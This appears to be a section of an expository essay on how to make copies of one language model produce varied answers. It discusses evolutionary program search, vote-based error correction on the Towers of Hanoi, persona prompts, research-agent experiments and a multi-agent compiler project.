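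Other methods add randomness from outside the model. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists several, including String Seed of Thought, which uses random strings to vary the answers. In the map game, copies did better when told to choose a first point at random, which also changed the request and not the temperature. *PRISM* (2026) trains models to produce different kinds of solution on demand, because repeated sampling from an ordinary post-trained model keeps producing the same few approaches.

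### Searches that build on earlier attempts

Random sampling can reach solutions that a copy would almost never write from scratch if the system keeps its best results and builds on them. Suppose a program needs four successive improvements, and a copy that sees the current version has a 5 per cent chance of making the next one. Its chance of making all four in one attempt is about 1 in 160,000 (0.05⁴). If a scorer can detect each improvement and the system saves it, the copies need on average about 20 attempts for each, or 80 in total.

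Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) are built on this idea. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve works:

1. The system keeps a collection of programs, each of which represents a possible solution.
2. A language model receives some of the better programs and proposes changes to them.
3. A scorer, usually supplied by the user, runs the new programs and measures how well they do.
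4. The best ones join the collection, and the cycle starts again.

The same model can make every proposal, but its copies receive different programs and so have different starting points.

These searches can also settle too early on a worse solution. Suppose a collection holds 64 programs, and in each cycle the better half replaces the other half with modified versions of itself. If one program and its descendants always stay in the better half, they double in number every cycle and fill the collection after six cycles. By then every other lineage is gone, including any that would have led to a better program.

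To prevent this, some systems divide the collection into "islands" that mostly develop separately and only occasionally exchange programs. With four islands of 16 programs, one line can take over its own island in four cycles, but three others survive until the islands exchange programs. The arrangement resembles the changing pairs in Derex and Boyd's experiment. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions that AlphaEvolve can also use MAP-Elites. This method keeps good programs of different kinds, such as short and long ones, so that they do not all compete.

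The islands don't make the model's proposals more original, but they give unusual programs time to improve before competing with the best one. Slow communication gave solutions the same kind of time in Lazer and Friedman's simulation.

It is less clear how much the islands contribute in practice. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system that uses islands, beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems with matched budgets. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9. But these systems differ in many ways, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of separation. To do that, researchers would need to run one system with a single population and with several, using the same model, scorer and number of calls.

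A decomposition tree could run a search like this for any sub-question whose answers can be scored reliably, such as finding the cheapest route for a tunnel. This would be much harder for a sub-question like which risks matter, because a scorer made from the same model might reject the unusual answers that the islands had preserved.

### A million steps without an error

Some tasks require many correct steps in a row but no new ideas. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested one such task, the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A copy of the model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would have practically no chance of completing the puzzle alone.

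Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy received the current position, the previous move and the rules for finding the next move, and returned that move and the resulting position. Copies answered independently until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and the next step started from that answer.

If a vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance of completing s steps without an error is

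[1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k]^(−s)

where k is the required lead. When p is 0.999, a lead of two votes gives about a 35 per cent chance of completing the puzzle, and a lead of three gives about 99.9 per cent. The lead needs to grow very slowly, since a billion steps would require only four votes. The system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally easy and that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked this beforehand by having the model answer 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times. The result is encouraging, but a check of this size could easily miss a few very difficult steps. If copies usually failed on 20 of the million steps, a random sample of 10,000 would include none of those 20 about 82 per cent of the time.

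A single step like that could ruin the solution. Suppose that on one step copies give the right answer only 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time. If an answer must lead by three votes to win, the right answer wins about 23 per cent of the time. If it must lead by ten, the right answer wins less than 2 per cent of the time.

Meyerson and colleagues tried to reduce shared mistakes by discarding suspicious answers. Preliminary tests had shown that when a copy's reasoning went wrong, its answer was often very long or incorrectly formatted. Accuracy fell to around 90 per cent for answers longer than about 700 tokens. The system therefore discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the format, without trying to repair it, and requested a new one.

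Discarding long or badly formatted answers mattered more for shared errors than for the average error rate. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps in the whole puzzle. When Meyerson and colleagues allowed long answers and repaired faulty formats, both votes were wrong on many more steps. Discarding those answers removed some of these shared errors, but not all.

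One step needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some copies mistook the first disk on one list, number 14, for the top disk, which was number 2. In the examples Meyerson and colleagues print, two copies made this mistake and chose the same illegal move. But they described the resulting position differently, so their votes counted for different answers. If they had described the same position, both votes would have gone to one wrong answer, making it a closer competitor to the correct one. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt in such cases, because repeating it in the same words can lead copies to misread it the same way.

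The experiment is strong evidence that similar copies can still do long, routine work reliably. The sampling temperature was only 0.1, which suits a task where the most likely answer is almost always right. But the copies had nothing to explore, because the researchers had given them the strategy and divided the task into steps.

Meyerson and colleagues also report an early test in which copies had to divide the problem themselves. To multiply two large numbers, some copies proposed ways to split the calculation in two, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent with six-digit numbers. Multiplication has well-known methods that copies can propose and recognise. On the transit question, a copy would first have to propose a split that included the later decades, and a majority would then have to vote for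 it over the usual division into usefulness, cost and risk.

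## Can different prompts, roles or assignments restore the variation?

A parent can give each copy a different input without changing the weights, such as a different character, approach, set of documents or part of the problem. Some of these changes mainly affect how an answer reads, so ten answers in ten different voices can all leave out the same risk.

The table shows each change applied to the transit question and matches it to the ways group members can differ: starting point, information, prior belief, method and random draws.

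| What the parent varies | Example | Difference it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | One copy answers as a cautious accountant, another as an ambitious mayor | Wording, and perhaps prior belief |
| Method | One copy compares similar projects, another assumes that the line has failed and looks for the reason | Method, and often starting point |
| Information | One copy reads flood maps, another reads employment forecasts | Information |
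| Work | One copy estimates costs, another lists risks | Information and starting point |

### Personas on one model

A persona prompt tells a copy to answer as a given kind of expert or character. If the prompt "You are a hydrologist" makes a copy more likely to mention flooding, it may alert the parent to a risk that would otherwise have been missed. The prompt doesn't help the parent if the copy only describes cost overruns in a hydrologist's vocabulary. Either way, the prompt doesn't give the copy any knowledge of hydrology that the weights lack.

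Expert personas do not reliably make a single copy more accurate, and on some tasks they make it less accurate. But personas could still help a group if they led copies to fail on different questions.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 agents on seven sets of questions, including school mathematics, science, formal logic and medicine. The agents ran on three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Some groups voted and others debated for four rounds. The personas were short descriptions such as "You are an expert mathematician" or "You are a careful logician".

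The table shows the best average accuracy each kind of group reached at any size. For groups that used a single model, this figure is the average over the three models.

| Group | Voting | Debate | Voters needed to match sixteen identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, same prompt | 65.5% | 65.5% | 16 |
| One model, different personas | 66.0% | 66.1% | 8 |
| Different models, same prompt | 71.5% | 71.3% | 4 |
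| Different models and personas | 76.9% | 77.4% | 2 |

Personas raised voting accuracy by about half a percentage point when every voter was a copy of one model, and by more than five points when the voters came from different models. Yang and colleagues' most detailed comparison of personas uses only groups that mix different models. Going by its results for the seven sets of questions, personas raised accuracy by 4.4 to 6.1 points, depending on the size of the group. (The averages printed for the larger groups show bigger gains, but they do not match the results they summarise.) We cannot assume that a tree that uses one model would get any of this gain.

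The study does not establish why personas help mixed groups much more than groups of copies. One possible reason is that mixed groups have closer votes. Suppose fourteen of sixteen copies of one model choose the same wrong answer, and adding personas switches three of them to the right one. The wrong answer still wins, eleven to five. If a mixed group had favored the wrong answer by nine to seven, the same three changes would have reversed the result.

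Formal logic was an exception to the weak single-model results. Averaged over the five group sizes, personas raised voting accuracy by 7.8 points for Qwen and 8.7 for Llama, but only 0.8 for Mistral. Those gains alone would add about 0.8 points to the average over all seven sets, more than the improvement in the table, so the other six sets probably gained nothing on average or lost a little.

Even the gains in logic may not come from variety. The four kinds of group had either different personas or none, so a persona could help just by being a better prompt. Telling every copy to be a careful logician might work equally well. Yang and colleagues' results with GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, suggest this may be so. Two copies with the ordinary prompt got none of the logic questions right, while two with personas got 35.7 per cent. Guessing on a multiple-choice test would score well above zero,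 so those with the ordinary prompt probably gave their answers in a form that the scoring program could not read. Testing a group in which every copy had the same persona would show whether the gain came from variety or from the better prompt.

The advantage of mixed models also depends on what they are compared with. The 65.5 per cent in the table is an average over three models, and someone who knew which was best would use that one. On formal logic, Yang and colleagues compare mixed groups with the best single model, giving personas to both. In debates among four or more agents, the mixed groups scored 4.8 to 14.3 points higher. With voting, the gap was much smaller, and the mixed groups scored between 1.6 points lower and 4.0 points higher. One question is worth about 0.8 points on this test, so the voting results range from two questions behind to five ahead.

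### Counting effective channels

Yang and colleagues explain their results by the number of effective channels, meaning sources of information in the group's output that do not repeat one another. Two copies that reason in the same way provide one channel between them, and two that reason differently provide two. In their model, each new channel has a probability α of revealing any given piece of missing evidence. After K channels, the share of the original uncertainty that remains is at most

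(1 − α)^K

With an α of 0.3, 70 per cent is left to find after one channel, 49 per cent after two and 24 per cent after four, so each later channel adds less. The calculation assumes that the channels are independent, so a parent cannot use it to work out how many channels ten copies provide.

To estimate that number without knowing the right answers, Yang and colleagues measure how similar each pair of outputs is, using cosine similarity as Jiang and colleagues did. The researchers arrange the similarities between all n outputs in a square table and divide every entry by n. The table then has n eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1 and describe how evenly the outputs spread over independent directions. The estimated number of channels is

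K* = 2^(−Σ λ_j log₂ λ_j)

The exponent is the entropy of the eigenvalues, which measures how evenly they are spread. For two outputs with similarity c, the eigenvalues are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. K* is 1 for two identical outputs and 2 for two with nothing in common. It is about 1.22 at a similarity of 0.9 and about 1.53 at 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7. If the two similarity scales are comparable, two different ideas would count as only about one and a half channels.

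K* rises when the outputs become more varied, but it does not measure whether the variety is useful. The table gives Yang and colleagues' results for voting on one set of science questions.

| Group | K* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, same prompt | 1.201 | 81.3% |
| One model, different personas | 1.349 | 81.5% |
| Different models, same prompt | 1.245 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 1.521 | 87.5% |

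Personas raised K* more than three times as much as different models did, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points with personas, compared with 2.5 with different models. In debates on the same questions, personas raised K* by a similar amount and accuracy fell by 0.7 points. On these questions, personas seem to have changed how the copies of one model wrote much more than which questions they got right. An operator who used K* to decide between adding personas and adding a second model would have chosen personas, the less accurate option.

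Yang and colleagues also calculated K* separately for agents that answered correctly and agents that answered wrongly. Across all their tests, the size and type of group alone explained 6.2 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Adding the overall K* raised this to 20.9 per cent, while adding the K* of the correct agents instead raised it to 39.3 per cent. Including the K* of the wrong agents as well raised it only to 39.6 per cent. They conclude that groups benefit when agents reach the right answer by different routes, and that variety among wrong answers adds almost nothing.

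Part of this relationship is probably automatic, because K* tends to rise with the number of outputs even when they are no more varied. At a similarity of 0.9 between every pair, two outputs give a K* of 1.22 and sixteen give 1.76. When more agents answer correctly, the K* for correct agents is calculated from more outputs, so higher accuracy can raise this K* as well as result from it. A parent also could not use this K* to improve a group's answers, because calculating it requires already knowing which answers are right.

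The result for wrong agents concerns their reasoning more than their final choices. Ten copies can each reason differently and still choose the same wrong option. A majority vote works better when the wrong votes are split among different options, as they were on the hardest step of the Towers of Hanoi experiment.

### Asking for different approaches

Telling a copy how to search can change its answer more than assigning it a role. Suppose the parent tells one copy to look for comparable transit projects, and tells another to imagine that the line is half empty in twenty years and explain what happened. The second copy has a reason to consider employers leaving the city centre, whatever its role.

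*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) tested instructions of this kind on machine-learning competitions, with tasks such as sorting images or detecting insults in comments. For each competition, an agent had 24 hours to write up to five draft programs and then correct and improve them. The researchers measured variety by the kinds of machine-learning model the agent planned to use in its first drafts.

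The system around a model considerably affected this variety. When OpenAI's o3 ran in the AIDE system, two kinds of model accounted for 70 per cent of its first drafts. With the same weights in another system, AIRA, it took four kinds to reach 68 per cent. AIRA asks for a different solution each time and shows o3 descriptions of its earlier drafts. It also asks for one very simple solution, then two moderately complex ones, then two advanced ones.

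Across six language models, agents with more varied drafts also won more medals, which the benchmark awards for scores that would have placed well among the human entries. But the stronger models also produced more varied drafts, so their ability could explain both the variety and the medals. Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore tested a single model, DeepSeek-R1, on 22 competitions, using two versions of AIRA with ten runs of each. They kept the instructions that encourage variety for some agents and told others to propose ideas similar to their earlier ones.

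Telling agents to repeat themselves reduced the variety of models they used, as intended. They used no more than two kinds of model in 70 per cent of competitions, compared with 40 per cent for agents that kept the usual instructions. The share of their attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one version of the system and 8.4 in the other.

About half of this fall came from two competitions in which agents had to convert written text into the words people would say aloud. Agents with less varied ideas kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and running out of time. Agents with more varied ideas sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also had other drafts that worked. In these competitions, variety mainly protected agents against choosing something they could not carry out. This portfolio effect doesn't require any one draft to be original, and it could become less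 important as models get better at programming.

The experiment shows that asking for similar ideas is harmful. It is weaker evidence that asking for different ideas helps, because no group in the main comparison had neutral instructions. The difference in medals therefore combines any gain from asking for different ideas with any loss from asking for similar ones.

In separate runs, Audran-Reiss and colleagues removed all the instructions about variety and changed only the temperature. Temperature had no effect on the share of medals, although a rating based on head-to-head comparisons improved at higher temperatures. The researchers suspect that temperature also affected how well the agents wrote programs, which could have hidden a benefit. On this task, at least, changing the instructions had a clearer effect than changing the temperature.

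Most parents could use AIRA's arrangement by asking for proposals one at a time and showing each copy the earlier ones, but the proposals would still be limited to methods the model can generate.

### Different starting directions

A parent can also assign each copy a region to search and leave the method to the copy. Researchers at Anthropic tried this on an open problem in AI safety. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The strong model had to learn which of two chat responses people prefer. The copies' score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

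(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy here is what the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher scored 60 per cent, the student scored 75 and the best possible score was 80, the method would have recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher and the best possible score. Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap.

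Each copy had its own workspace, could submit as many methods for scoring as it liked, and shared findings with the others through a forum. In one team, each copy received a different vague research direction. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one direction was to use tools for examining the inside of a model, and another was to give some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine received no directions.

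The team with directions recovered 0.97 of the gap after five days, or 800 hours of work across the nine copies. The team without them progressed more slowly and reached almost three times the human result, or somewhat below 0.69. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each team's ideas into eleven families, then calculated the entropy of the distribution. Entropy would be about 3.17 bits if the nine copies worked in nine different families, and zero if they all worked in one. The copies with directions stayed spread out, while those without soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers.

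This closely resembles the map game, where copies did much better when told to start at random points. In both cases, a short addition to the prompt gave the copies different starting points, and they could then use each other's results. Research is much more open-ended than searching a map, so the result is encouraging for decomposition trees.

This comparison covers only two teams. Members of a team shared their findings, so its nine copies are not nine independent tests, and one lucky discovery could have improved the whole team's results. Sharing could also explain some of the convergence in the team without directions, because its members may have copied early successes as well as preferring the same ideas from the start. The directions may also have contained useful hints. Running several teams of each kind, with and without the forum, would help separate these effects, as would giving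 a whole team one direction from the list.

Some of the score may also reflect methods that suited one dataset. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, two tasks that the copies had not worked on. When Anthropic used its full training system to try one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

In preliminary runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. Copies that worked from this pool did much worse than copies given vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice, and a copy committed to one could not easily change course. The pool also leaned heavily towards a few approaches, including self-training. More rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced this imbalance but did not remove it.

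The imbalance is a problem for decomposition trees, where the top call has to write the directions. If it uses the same model as the copies below it, its list may have the same gaps as their answers. The preliminary runs do not isolate this effect, because the ideas in the pool were also more specific than the directions. But they suggest that a person, another model or an existing list of methods might be a better source of directions than another copy.

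Agreement on a method is not always a problem. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a later Anthropic project in which copies of Claude looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of other models. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Anthropic reports that 98 per cent of the proposed methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The copies still closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score across the ten kinds of behaviour. When a good method has already been published, improving it may be more useful than looking for another.

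These projects also had automatic scores, which could reveal that a popular idea did not work. Many questions in a tree have no such score, and copies given different directions can still misjudge evidence in the same way. For example, nine copies could investigate nine different risks of a transit plan and all accept the same flawed passenger forecast. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that shared weights, data and training may make the results of AI research more correlated than those of human research. Even correct results could then lead to an overconfident judgement that a system is safe.

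### Different documents and tools

Giving copies different documents can reduce the errors they share, because some of those errors come from what they read. Suppose copies estimate how many passengers a line will carry, and 40 per cent of the variance in each estimate's error comes from the model's weights, 40 per cent from the forecast the copy reads and 20 per cent from random draws.

If sixteen copies read the same forecast, their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and their average is worth about 1.2 independent estimates. If each reads a different forecast and the forecasts' errors are independent, the correlation falls to 0.4 and the average is worth about 2.3. Adding more copies and forecasts helps very little, because the part of the error that comes from the weights stays the same and limits the average to the worth of 2.5 independent estimates.

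Much of this gain comes from the forecasts rather than the number of copies. One copy that read all sixteen and gave them equal weight would produce an estimate worth 1.6 on the same scale. Separate copies are more useful when the documents are too long for one copy to read carefully, or when the first document a copy reads would affect how it interprets the rest.

When copies read separately, they may all miss a connection between two documents. In preliminary tests, Wen and colleagues found that placing all the findings in every research copy's own workspace worked better than letting the copies search a shared database, whether by keyword or with a more flexible tool. Copies that could browse came across findings they would not have known to search for. A parent could let copies read separately at first and share their notes later, much as the groups with intermittent contact did in the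 route-finding experiment.

Tools can supply information that no copy has. A program that simulates floods gives the same result whichever copy runs it, and its errors don't come from the model's weights. Two copies that run it with different rainfall figures learn different things, even if their instructions are otherwise identical.

### Different parts of the work

Copies sometimes need different tasks more than different ideas. For example, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini asked sixteen Claude Opus 4.6 agents to write a compiler that could compile the Linux operating system. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

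The project had no coordinator. Each agent chose its own next task, usually the most obvious remaining problem. To claim a task, an agent saved a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version control software made the second agent choose another.

This worked well at first, because the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests and each agent could take a different one. Later, each agent worked on compiling a different small program. This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling the kernel is one large task, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, which made them no more useful than one agent.

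Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler that already handles the kernel correctly. His new testing program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the agents' compiler had mishandled at least one of them, and switching some back to GCC helped find which. Different agents could then work on different bugs in different files.

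Suppose the agents' compiler mishandles 20 files, and each agent tests it on a random tenth of the kernel. Each agent will get two of the faulty files on average. Together, 16 agents will get about 16 of the 20, since each file has an 81.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of going to at least one agent. When every agent compiled the whole kernel, they all hit the same failure first.

This approach divides the work among the agents. Personas would not have helped, because a cautious engineer and a bold one who both compile the whole kernel see the same error message and have good reason to fix the same bug. Once each agent had its own bug to fix, they could all share the same beliefs and the same competent method. The testing program made the random selection, so the agents did not have to think of different places to look.

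Dividing a task can also hide problems that involve several parts at once. Some pairs of kernel files failed together even though each file worked separately. An agent that tests a random tenth of the files has only about a one in a hundred chance of getting both files in a given pair, so Carlini had to add another procedure to find these pairs. A parent that divides the transit question faces the same difficulty when a cost and a risk matter only in combination.

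Carlini also gave some agents roles, most of them defined by task. One agent merged duplicate code, because the others often rewrote functions that already existed. Another made the compiler faster, a third made the programs it produced more efficient, and a fourth maintained the documentation. A fifth had to criticise the design from the viewpoint of a Rust developer. That instruction is partly a persona, but it also gave the agent a separate job and permission to restructure the code. When a system with named roles does well, the benefit may come from jobs like these and have little to do with the personas.

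The project had no comparison group, so it does not show how much faster sixteen agents were than one, or how well they would have done with a coordinator. It also shows some limits of dividing the work. New features often broke older ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's weaknesses but could not. To start Linux on ordinary PC processors, the compiler had to produce 16-bit code that fitted within 32 kilobytes. The agents' version took up more than 60, and they never got it small enough, so the finished compiler uses GCC for that step.
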